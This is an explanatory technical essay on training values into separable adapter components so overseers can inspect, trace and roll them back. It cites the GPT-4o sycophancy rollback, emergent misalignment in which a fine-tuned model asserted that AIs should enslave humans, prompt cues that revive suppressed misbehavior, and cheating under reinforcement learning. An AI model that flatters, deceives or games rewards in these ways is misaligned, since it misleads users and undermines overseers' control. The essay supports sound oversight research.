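# Keeping Trained Behaviors Separable in a Model's Weights for Auditing and Rollback

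## What separable value components are and why an overseer would want them

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train all of a model's skills, habits and values into one shared set of weights. A separable value component would be a part of the weights that carries a single trained disposition, such as honesty or a readiness to refuse dangerous requests. An overseer, such as the company's safety team, an outside auditor or a regulator, could examine the component, trace it to the training that produced it, and remove it without changing the rest of the model.

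### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company watched early usage for two days and changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

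The rollback restored an entire earlier model, so users lost any benefits of the update along with the sycophancy. The update had combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's first account that April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. In a more informative account in May, OpenAI wrote that each change "had looked beneficial individually", but that the changes may have tipped the model into sycophancy once combined. One of them was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the company had no deployment test for sycophancy at the time, so its launch results could not show how much each change contributed.

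The case shows both a benefit and a limit of separable components. If the effect of the thumbs signal had been confined to its own part of the weights, OpenAI could have removed that part and kept the rest. But if the harm came from the combination of changes, as the company suspects, no single part contained it, and it is less obvious which one to remove.

Developers still usually make decisions about whole models. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra altogether in September 2026. Going back to an earlier model becomes unattractive once the faulty training is several versions old. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI eventually traced this to a reward meant for an optional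 "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The reward applied only under that personality, yet the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

By the time OpenAI understood this, GPT-5.5 was already in training. The company retired the personality, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, it added an instruction against goblins to the prompt. None of these steps removes anything from an existing model's weights. The prompt instruction is an example of suppression, which hides a behavior but leaves its cause in the weights. A verbal tic is neither a value nor a skill, but the way OpenAI describes this one spreading from one reward to the whole model doesn't seem specific to goblins.

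### Training stages and weight differences

Training produces the shared weights in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these stages for a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter stages follow. The first uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the second teaches the model to handle long documents. The result is the base model, meaning the model to which later changes apply.

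Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one; Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO) for this. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many of Olmo 3's rewards come from automatic checks of correctness, while OpenAI's rewards for GPT-4o also covered safety and whether users like the answer. Post-training, where most deliberate shaping of values happens, took about nine days for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, compared with about 47 days for training the base model.

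Write θ for the full list of weights. A weight difference Δ is the weights after a piece of training minus the weights before it. Anyone with a saved copy, or checkpoint, from each stage can compute it. *Olmo 3* comes with all of its checkpoints, and *Represented but misread* (2026) follows post-training step by step in two further models with staged releases, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. For a model with the three post-training stages above,

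θ_final = θ_base + Δ_SFT + Δ_DPO + Δ_RL.

This equation is true of any such model by arithmetic, so an overseer can learn very little about behavior from it. Storing the differences doesn't by itself make them separable, because each training step starts from the current weights, and Δ_RL is therefore fitted to a model that already contains Δ_SFT and Δ_DPO. Subtracting Δ_RL from the finished model restores an earlier checkpoint, but subtracting Δ_SFT produces a model that never existed during training, in which Δ_DPO and Δ_RL are added to weights they weren't trained on.

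Merging, by contrast, combines several trained models, or their weight differences, into one model through arithmetic on the weights, without further training. Developers do this routinely. For example, the team behind the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 ran the 100-billion-token training stage twice in parallel and merged the results.

It is not obvious that adding or averaging weights should produce a working model at all. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the shared starting point as the main reason. The units inside a network can trade places without changing what the network computes, so two networks trained from scratch will generally have their units in unrelated orders, and averaging them mixes parts that do different jobs. Models tuned from one base keep the order they inherited. They also stay close together, and closeness limits the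 damage. If θ₁ and θ₂ are two such models and K is a bound on how sharply the loss (the training error) curves, then

loss at the midpoint − average of the two losses ≤ (K/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

Small differences from a common base therefore merge with little added loss. The bound is on the average error over a dataset, so a rare but important behavior can change a lot while the average hardly moves.

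### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, which makes each Δ as large as the model. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while leaving the base model frozen, and that they can attach or detach afterwards. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A model contains many weight matrices. For one of them, W0, with d rows and k columns, LoRA writes

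W = W0 + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. For an input x the layer computes W0x + BAx (with a constant scaling factor on the second term). Training adjusts only A and B. B starts at zero, so at the first step the adapted model is identical to the base model, and everything that BA contains later comes from the adapter's own training.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 4096 × 16 weights in each of B and A, 131,072 in all, or 0.8% of the matrix. Hu and colleagues used rank-4 adapters on only some of the matrices in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and cut the size of a saved checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customized versions then take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. The researchers wanted to save storage and switch quickly between tasks. Switching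 means subtracting BA to recover W0, which an overseer would call a rollback, and then adding another task's adapter.

In practice, subtracting BA from the merged weights may not recover W0 exactly. Models often store their weights in a 16-bit format, and adding a small BA to a large W0 can round part of BA away. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested the effect of merging on 51 adapters trained to keep a model from changing its answers in response to cues in the prompt, which is a disposition rather than a skill. To meet a standard set in advance, the merged and unmerged versions had to give the same answer on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts, and three headline rates could differ by at most 0.02. Three of the 51 adapters passed. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, and merging visibly weakened the effect of one training method on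 both models in the study, probably because its update was small and spread out. An overseer who wants exact removal should keep the adapter in its own file, or at least keep an untouched copy of W0.

A separable component must also be large enough to hold the behavior it is meant to contain. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized post-training datasets, but falls behind when the data exceed the adapter's capacity, as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, because such training conveys very little information. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit per attempt, come to 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight model in that experiment has around 3 million weights. Thinking Machines tested capabilities and did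 not train with a reward that scores honesty, but the same arithmetic ought to hold for one. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure, even when they score equally, so what an auditor learns from inspecting adapters may not transfer to fully fine-tuned models.

### The proposal

With these pieces the proposal fits on one line. Start from a base model θ0, train each behavior into its own component, and assemble the deployed model as

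θ = θ0 + Δ1 + Δ2 + ... + Δn.

This form is standard in model merging. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) uses it to write a direct merge of adapters that each carry one skill, such as competition mathematics or programming, with an optional multiplier on each term. In the oversight version, some components each carry a disposition instead, such as refusing dangerous requests, admitting uncertainty, or tone.

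An overseer would have three uses for such a model. The first is inspection. A component is small compared with the whole model, and a tester can run the model with and without it on the same prompts and compare the answers. The second is tracing. If every Δ has a record of its data, reward and date, a bad behavior that disappears when Δ4 is removed points to one training run. In the goblin case, OpenAI did the equivalent by searching through reward signals, months after the first complaints. The third is removal, which would have let OpenAI take out one part of the April 2025 update and keep the rest.

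Anyone who has the model's files can remove its refusal component as easily as an overseer can remove a faulty one. The scheme therefore suits models whose weights stay under the developer's control better than models anyone can download.

### Four tests of separability

Separability is the degree to which a component can be inspected, credited with its effects, and removed without changing other behaviors. Storing a component's weights in a separate file does not establish that it is separable. Four tests cover most of what needs to be checked.

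Let f_i be a score for behavior i, such as the share of answers that flatter the user. **Selective removal** means that subtracting Δi lowers f_i to the level the model would have had without that training and leaves the scores for all other behaviors unchanged. That level is rarely zero, since a base model trained on human writing has dispositions of its own. Removing an honesty component, for example, leaves whatever honesty the rest of the model supports. The requirement on the other scores is harder to check, because the list of other behaviors has no natural end. OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025 looked good partly because they didn't include one for sycophancy.

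**Additivity** requires a component to have the same effect whatever else is attached. The measure of failure is the interaction of two components, borrowed from the statistics of experiments:

interaction = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither).

In a hypothetical example, a model flatters in 5% of answers with neither component, 8% with only the first and 9% with only the second. If the effects added, the model with both would flatter in 12% of answers. If it instead flatters in 30%, the interaction is 30 − 8 − 9 + 5 = 18 percentage points, and a reviewer who had tested each component alone would have approved both. OpenAI suspects this pattern in the GPT-4o update, although those changes went into one training process rather than separate components.

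The formula's value depends on the scale of f. Suppose a behavior occurs 50% of the time with neither component, 80% with either one alone, and 94% with both. The interaction is −16 percentage points, but on a log-odds scale it is zero, because each component multiplies the odds of the behavior by four whether or not the other is present. An auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results. The number of checks also grows quickly. Ten components make 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, and a trio can be harmful even if every pair in it is harmless. Separate training can also produce weaker skills than joint training. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) found that one auditing skill was weak in two separately trained adapters and in every merge of them, but much stronger after joint training.

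**Correct attribution** means that the component blamed for a behavior is the one that produces it. The most direct check is to retrain without the suspect data and see whether the behavior is missing, which takes a lot of compute for a large model but much less for an adapter. Attribution can be correct but incomplete, as with the goblin mentions in OpenAI's models. Retiring the Nerdy personality reduced them in GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and describes a loop in which a model's outputs become training material for later models. If one component's outputs are used to train another, the behavior ends up in both.

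**Durability** means that a removed behavior stays removed through ordinary further training. The usual check is a relearning test, which fine-tunes the model briefly after the removal to see how fast the behavior returns. The fair baseline is a model that never had the behavior. If every other component is free of the behavior, the model without Δi should relearn it no faster than the baseline does. Faster relearning suggests that traces of the behavior remain elsewhere in the weights.

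A component can pass some of these tests and fail others. It may be removable from today's model without affecting other behaviors, but interact badly with a component the developer adds next month. A pass therefore applies only to the combination of components the overseer tested.

### Values, capabilities and knowledge

Engineers developed most of these tools for skills, and much of the evidence concerns skills or topics of knowledge. A skill, or capability, is something the model can do, such as solving an equation. Knowledge is a body of facts, such as virology. A value here is a disposition, meaning what the model tends to do when it could do otherwise. Researchers have tried removing all three, in some experiments by subtracting a task vector (the change in weights from fine-tuning on one task), but success with a skill does not guarantee success with a value.

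One reason is that skills and topics are limited to particular domains. A tester can ask virology questions to see whether the knowledge is gone, and chemistry questions to see whether related knowledge survived. Honesty affects behavior across domains, including answers about virology, comments on code and a model's reports about its own work. This creates some difficulty for the proposal, since a useful value component must change behavior in every domain, while selective removal requires that taking it out change nothing else.

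It is also hard to tell whether a component contains a value or something narrower. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas much like those in one of its misbehavior tests. The model misbehaved less on that test, but its scores on separate automated audits did not improve. Training on documents about the company's constitution for its model Claude, and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, did carry over to situations unlike the training data. A component trained only on the dilemmas might be labeled "good conduct" and pass the misbehavior test while containing little more than a habit for handling that kind of dilemma.

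The opposite error is to put a narrow label on a broad change. The change can be broad because of emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions, most of them unrelated to code. For example, it asserted that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*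 that the misalignment spreads unevenly across questions.

A training log that listed such a component as "coding style" would describe the data correctly but mislead anyone who used it to predict behavior. A separate adapter does not prevent the spread, since the misaligned checkpoints that Zhou and Rodolà studied were LoRA adapters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a partial explanation: a model can learn the narrow task alone, but the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and efficient. This may be tolerable for rollback, because detaching the adapter removes both the coding habit and the wider misalignment. It is a more serious problem for inspection, because an overseer who tests the component only on code will miss most of what it does.

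## Training each behavior into its own adapter

Researchers have given single behaviors their own adapters in two ways. Some put a wanted value, such as honesty, in an adapter that stays in the deployed model, where an overseer could detach it later. Others use an adapter to carry an unwanted trait while the model trains on something else, then discard the adapter before release. Researchers who keep the adapters mostly measure how well the assembled model behaves. They rarely delete one component to see what else changes, even though rollback depends on that test. Experiments with discarded adapters provide more evidence about separability because they always include a deletion, although researchers designed them for a different purpose.

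### Modules for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

*Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) describes TrinityX, the closest match to the proposal, and applies it to LLaMA-2 7B and three other models of similar size. The researchers freeze the base weights and train three low-rank modules independently. They train the helpfulness module on 20,000 instructions with answers, the harmlessness module on 27,186 safe question-and-answer pairs, and the honesty module on 5,678 samples built from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with several true and false answers each.

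Kashyap and colleagues don't simply add the three weight differences to the base model, because they expect the modules to interfere with one another. Instead, a small trained network called a router mixes the modules' outputs while the model runs. At each feed-forward layer (a part of the network that processes every token separately), module i turns the current internal state h into an output y_i. The router looks at h and assigns the modules probabilities π_i that sum to one. Each module also has a fixed weight γ_i, and these sum to one as well. The combined output is

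y = π₁γ₁y₁ + π₂γ₂y₂ + π₃γ₃y₃,

which the layer adds to h and rescales.

The tests cover values rather than skills. Helpfulness is the share of 805 instructions on which TrinityX's answer wins a comparison judged by GPT-4o. Harmfulness is the share of answers that a moderation model flags as unsafe, and honesty is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. On LLaMA-2 7B, the full system scored far higher than H³Fusion, an earlier system that also combines separately tuned models, on helpfulness (96.75% vs. 80.00%) and honesty (98.66% vs. 41.73%), but gave slightly more unsafe answers (30.03% vs. 28.80%).

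The results for tuning on one value at a time are more relevant to an overseer. LLaMA-2 7B gave unsafe answers only 2.13% of the time when tuned for honesty, but 23.10% of the time when tuned for harmlessness. The harmlessness version also scored higher on honesty, 80.17% against 63.01%. If these figures are right, the modules' names describe their training data better than their effects, and removing the "honesty" module could make the model much less harmless. Some of the failures that Kashyap and colleagues list also suggest that the names are a poor guide to the effects. When asked whether vaccines cause autism, the system answered under the honesty heading that some studies suggest a possible link.

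Nobody has reported deleting one of the three modules. Kashyap and colleagues note that a developer could reverse the sign of a module that encodes an unwanted behavior, but their experiments switch off other parts of the system, such as the router and the penalties used in training it. Deleting one module can also strengthen the other two, because the mixing formula multiplies each module's output by a router weight and a fixed weight. Suppose both sets of weights treat the three modules equally, so that each output enters with weight 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If an overseer deletes one module and each set of weights is rescaled to sum to one, each remaining output enters with weight 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, more than twice its original weight, even though the remaining modules themselves are unchanged. An engineer could keep the old weights instead, but the router would still have been trained with all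 three modules present.

There are two reasons not to rely heavily on the TrinityX numbers. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that separate modules consistently beat traditional fine-tuning, yet traditional fine-tuning has the higher average score in five of the six pairs of configurations they compare. They also describe modules that operate on internal states of 4,096 numbers, but their settings list an input of 500 word-frequency features, so it is unclear which design produced the results.

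### Adapters beside an untouched base model

A LoRA adapter changes the internal states at every layer it touches, and all later layers then work from the changed states. Disentangled Safety Adapters avoid this. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, place the safety parameters in a side network that reads the base model's internal states but never writes to them. The two meet only at the output. If z_base and z_adapter are the scores that each gives to every possible next token, the model draws the next token from

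softmax[λ · z_base + (1 − λ) · z_adapter],

where softmax converts scores into probabilities and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator can change at any time. At λ = 1 the adapter has no influence and the output is exactly the base model's. Rollback to the base model is therefore guaranteed by the design, with none of the rounding problems that come with subtracting a merged adapter.

Krishna and colleagues at Apple used the same idea for two jobs. As a guardrail, the side network only classifies text as safe or unsafe, and it doesn't change the base model's own dispositions. A side network with 25 million parameters, attached to a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 0.88 at detecting unsupported claims in summaries, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A separate classifier of the same size scored 0.61, and one as large as the base model scored 0.89. The side network added less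 than 1% to the computation because the base model had already done most of the processing the task needed.

The other task, changing how the model answers, does concern a value. Krishna and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training, and trained adapters on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They measured safety with StrongREJECT, which scores how much specific and convincing help a model gives with forbidden requests, and general quality with MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following. Ordinary LoRA training cut the StrongREJECT score by 93% and kept 90% of the MT-Bench score. The best small side network cut the StrongREJECT score by only 45% and kept 91% of the MT-Bench score. A larger side network, which duplicates the base model's last two layers and trains the copies, achieved an 86% cut and kept 92%, using about 6%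 more computation.

The best trade-off came from using an alignment adapter only when a guardrail classifies the request as unsafe. With this setup, the small side network cut the StrongREJECT score by 93%, while the model kept 98% of its MT-Bench score. Part of that cut may come from poor writing, because StrongREJECT also gives low scores to unhelpful answers, and this side network's general quality fell quickly when it had little help from the base model. The larger side network, which writes better, cut the score by 83% with no discernible loss on MT-Bench.

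Krishna and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1, so their experiments include the case where a module is deleted. They never combined more than two modules, and only one of those carried a value, so they did not test whether removing one value leaves another intact. If two such adapters each read only the base model's states and each added to the next-token scores, their contributions at a single step would add exactly. Over a whole answer they might not, because each token that one adapter influences becomes part of the other's input.

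Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, also keep the base model frozen, but their safety module intervenes earlier. It reads the internal state at one middle-to-late layer and compresses it into a few hundred numbers. A small trained scorer rates how safe the compressed state is, and the module computes the direction in which the state would have to move to raise that score. It writes this correction into five to ten "bridge tokens", artificial tokens that it inserts after the user's prompt and updates as the answer grows. The base model can attend to them as it would to ordinary text.

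With this module, the share of successful attacks on Mistral-7B in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 77.2% to 17.2%, and refusals rose from 18.4% to 92.0%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, hardly changed. The largest drawback was that answers took 52% to 65% longer on a 3-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues also report large drops in a "harmful score", but the module's own scorer produces that number, so HarmBench is the better evidence. Their unguided baseline also serves as a deletion test, since removing the module restores the original model. Like the Apple experiments, this test involves a single value component.

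Chen and colleagues also tried adding the correction directly to the internal states of Llama-3.2-3B. The harmful score on one dataset was 13.29, compared with 7.84 using bridge tokens, and perplexity was 10.28, compared with 7.34. Keeping a component out of the base model's internal states may therefore have benefits beyond easy removal.

### Training value vectors to be independent

Side networks avoid interference by staying out of the shared weights. Multi-Value Alignment, by contrast, keeps the plain sum of weight differences and tries to train differences that don't interfere. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, train one LoRA adapter per value on LLaMA2-7B, using DPO on pairs of better and worse answers. They call the resulting weight differences value vectors. The first vector, θ₁, comes from ordinary training.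 The second minimizes

DPO loss of (base + θ₂) + α · HSIC(θ₂, θ₁),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A third vector would have penalties against both earlier ones.

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures statistical dependence. Take m paired samples of two variables. One table, K, records how similar every two samples are on the first variable, and another, L, does the same for the second. After centering both tables with a matrix H, the estimate is

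HSIC = trace(KHLH) / (m − 1)².

HSIC is large when samples that are similar on one variable are also similar on the other, even if the relation is nonlinear. Xu and colleagues also tried a penalty that only makes the vectors orthogonal, but HSIC generally gave better results.

Each vector trains on the base model alone. The penalty uses the earlier vectors for comparison, but the model in training doesn't contain them, so the vectors don't build on one another as ordinary training stages do.

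Xu and colleagues then search over weights for the vectors, letting each weight range from 0 to 1 on its own. Many merging methods require the weights to sum to one, which rules out using two values at full strength. On a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, two small reward models scored the answers, with higher scores being better:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
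| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Merging with neither change | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Free weights only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| HSIC penalty only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Most of the gain comes from the penalty. This is some of the more direct evidence that developers can train value components to combine better, and all of it concerns values. Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that more independent vectors align better, but it assumes that rewards change linearly with the weights near the base model. It also assumes that more dependent vectors lose more reward, which is close to the conclusion itself.

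Xu and colleagues came closer to a deletion test than the TrinityX experiments did. They tested each of two value vectors alone on the base model, which is what deleting the other would leave. Each vector performed about as well at its own value as one trained without the penalty, so the remaining value still works after a deletion. They didn't use the experiment to check whether the deleted value's score falls back to the base model's level, which selective removal also requires. When they added honesty as a third value, they compared only the merged models.

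### Adapters made to be thrown away

The throwaway design instead addresses training data that teach a wanted and an unwanted behavior together. Such data are common, and a developer may be unable to filter out the unwanted behavior. *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposed solving this by making the model misbehave before the training starts.

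The reason it can work lies in how training changes weights. Each step moves the weights by

Δθ = −η · ∇L,

where L is the prediction error, ∇L is its gradient (the direction and steepness of its increase) and η is a step size. When the model already predicts the training example well, the gradient is small and the weights barely move. Suppose the training text contains a harmful answer, and the model gives its next token a probability of 10%. With the usual loss, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If an attached adapter has already raised the probability to 95%, the push is proportional to 0.05, which is eighteen times smaller. The adapter has explained the bad part of the data, so the other weights have little left to learn from it. On the good part of the data the adapter makes no difference, ideally, and learning proceeds as usual.

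Zhou and colleagues trained a set of added parameters, which they call "security vectors", on 100 harmful examples. They froze these vectors and left them active while fine-tuning the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat on other data, then switched them off. The model did not pick up a disposition to answer harmful requests, even from 1,000 further harmful examples. When the data also contained a new task that mixed knowledge and skill, recalling invented personal profiles in a fixed format, the model learned it about as well as under ordinary fine-tuning.

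Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, developed the idea further at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. They first train a LoRA adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. Next they attach it, freeze it, and train a new adapter on the real task, whose data show both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Finally they discard the first adapter. In the notation used for weight differences,

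training: θ0 + Δ_unwanted + Δ_task, with only Δ_task changing

deployment: θ0 + Δ_task.

The deployed model therefore never existed during training, just like a model from which an overseer has subtracted an early training stage. If the effects of the two adapters added up, removing Δ_unwanted would remove only the unwanted trait. In practice it also removes some of the wanted trait, so the method is a useful test of additivity.

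The data used to train the unwanted trait does not have to resemble the task data. Riché and colleagues always drew the two datasets from different sources. Across six setups, adapters trained on data matched to the task suppressed the trait no better on average. A developer could therefore train one sycophancy adapter and reuse it in many training runs.

Two variants add gates, which let the frozen adapter act more strongly on some tokens than on others. In the gated version, each layer computes

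g(x) = σ(Wx + b),

a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each rank of the frozen adapter. Here x is the internal state at the current token and σ is a function that squeezes any number into that range. The adapter then contributes B(g(x) ⊙ Ax) instead of BAx, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. All gates start half open and learn 30 times faster than the task adapter, so that they settle before the task adapter has learned much. The complementary-gated version also multiplies the task adapter's contribution by 1 − g(x). Where the gate opens, the unwanted-trait adapter handles the token and the task adapter recedes, and where it closes the reverse happens. The aim of both variants is to save more of the wanted trait by making the task adapter less dependent on a partner that will soon be gone.

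### Results in nine setups

Riché and colleagues tested the three versions in nine setups, all with supervised fine-tuning. Six of the unwanted traits are dispositions a safety team would worry about, two are writing styles, and one is a new capability.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Kind of unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic prose | Style |
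| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Broad misalignment from bad medical advice | Value |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Broad misalignment from risky financial advice | Value |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | All capitals | Style |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Broad misalignment from dangerous sports advice | Value |
| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Broad misalignment from dangerous sports advice | Value |
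| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher | Capability |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All capitals | Hate speech | Value |
| Gemma 2 27B (no instruction training) | All capitals | Sycophancy | Value |

The main alternatives use the same principle. Inoculation prompting puts an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples and drops it afterwards. Preventative steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal states during training, pushing it toward the unwanted trait, and removes the vector at deployment. Another baseline blocks the internal directions associated with the trait, and a further one penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior on neutral prompts. To compare setups, Riché and colleagues rescaled the scores for both traits so that the model before fine-tuning scores 0. A score of 1 matches training on clean data for the wanted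 trait, and training on the mixed data with no protection for the unwanted trait.

Averaged over the nine setups, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. The gated version kept about as much of the wanted traits as preventative steering and suppressed unwanted traits more. The complementary-gated version kept about as much of the wanted traits as unprotected training and suppressed unwanted traits about as much as preventative steering. No method was best at both suppressing unwanted traits and keeping wanted ones. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and results vary a lot between setups, so the size of the adapters' advantage is uncertain, as is whether it would hold elsewhere.

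The design of the comparisons favored prompting and steering in some setups and put prompting at a disadvantage in others. In the four setups on broad misalignment, Riché and colleagues used the best of three variants for prompting and steering, while each inoculation adapter was a first attempt. They designed the last three setups in the table to be hard for prompting. An inoculation prompt has to bring out the unwanted trait, which it can't do if the model refuses, lacks the ability, or doesn't follow instructions reliably. An adapter only requires that the trait can be trained. In those three setups, prompting was among the weakest methods, steering did well in two, and all three kinds of inoculation adapter did well in every one.

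Only the cipher setup tests a capability. The training answers were in French, with each letter shifted by an amount that depended on its place in the word, so they contained no plain French words. With each of the three inoculation adapters, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher. However, the capability was weak to begin with. Even after training on 50,000 examples with no protection, the model's decoded French scored only slightly above 0.20 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

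The sycophancy setup shows how easily a component can learn more than the behavior it is named for. Gemma 2 27B had no instruction training, so an adapter trained on sycophantic answers would have learned to follow instructions as well as to flatter. Riché and colleagues first trained a temporary adapter for following instructions and kept it attached while they trained the sycophancy adapter, which then had only flattery left to learn. Developers could use the same method to train value components they intend to keep.

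### Why some of the wanted trait disappears

Two control experiments help explain the losses. When Riché and colleagues replaced the inoculation adapter with frozen random weights of the same overall size, the results resembled those of unprotected training, so the adapter has to contain something learned. When they used an adapter trained on an unrelated trait, both the wanted and the unwanted trait were weaker after its removal, but the unwanted trait fell much less than with the inoculation adapter.

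An adapter for the wrong trait can't account for the unwanted part of the data. A more likely explanation, which Riché and colleagues also suggest, is that the task adapter comes to depend on the other adapter, so some of what it has learned stops working when that adapter is removed. The same thing probably happens with the right adapter, in addition to the intended effect. This dependence is useful for the unwanted trait, because whatever the task adapter does learn of it may stop working at deployment, but it is harmful for the wanted trait. In most of the nine setups, the training error started lower with the inoculation adapter attached than without it, which directly supports the intended effect.

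This suggests that rolling back a behavior by detaching a kept component could damage other components that were trained alongside it, even if those are stored in separate files and have not been changed. Training every component on the base model alone, as Xu and colleagues do, avoids this particular dependence, but the components then cannot adjust to one another.

### Misbehavior that returns with the right prompt

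A model can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains a particular cue. Inoculation prompting is prone to this because the training instruction can become the cue. Riché and colleagues looked for such cues in three setups, using system prompts that should not call for the unwanted trait. Some negated the inoculation prompt ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant"), some copied its sentence structure, some used its key words in a harmless context, and others only mentioned the subject of the training data.

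After inoculation prompting, all four kinds of prompt brought back unwanted behavior. The plain inoculation adapter produced no new triggers in these three setups. This fits the design, since the unwanted trait appeared in training when a set of weights was present, and a user can't restore those weights with a prompt. The gated version had a few weak triggers in one setup, and the complementary-gated version had clear ones in two, although they were weaker than those from prompting. The variants that preserve more of the wanted trait therefore lose some of this protection.

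Handwritten prompts can miss triggers, so Riché and colleagues also used a language model as an automated auditor, which searched for harmful behavior in 20 ten-turn conversations with each model it audited. They pooled the 50 worst prompts from each and tried all of them on every model. The prompts did not make models trained with the plain or gated adapter significantly more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence. The audit covered two setups, and the auditor didn't search the complementary-gated models, which had shown the most triggers of the three.

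Models trained with any of the inoculation methods could still produce the unwanted trait when a prompt openly asked for it, and they did so more readily than models trained on clean data. Riché and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning by any method erodes some of the original model's refusals. None of the nine setups includes a relearning test, so it is unknown how quickly the trait would return with further training.

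The largest gap is in reinforcement learning, where nobody has reported a test of inoculation adapters. In supervised fine-tuning the examples are fixed, so an attached adapter affects only what the model learns from them. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so an adapter for cheating would make it cheat more often while it explores, and the reward could then reinforce the cheating. Inoculation prompts can shift exploration toward unwanted strategies in the same way, although Riché and colleagues also cite a report that such prompts reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the reinforcement learning of production models. The gap matters for cases like the GPT-4o update, in which OpenAI suspected a reward signal. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test a different kind of removable adapter in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*.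 They used gradient routing, which chooses which weights may learn from the training data according to the data's label. Detaching one adapter nearly eliminated cheating on an arithmetic task, while inoculation prompting and preventative steering only reduced it.

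## Confining a capability to one module during pretraining

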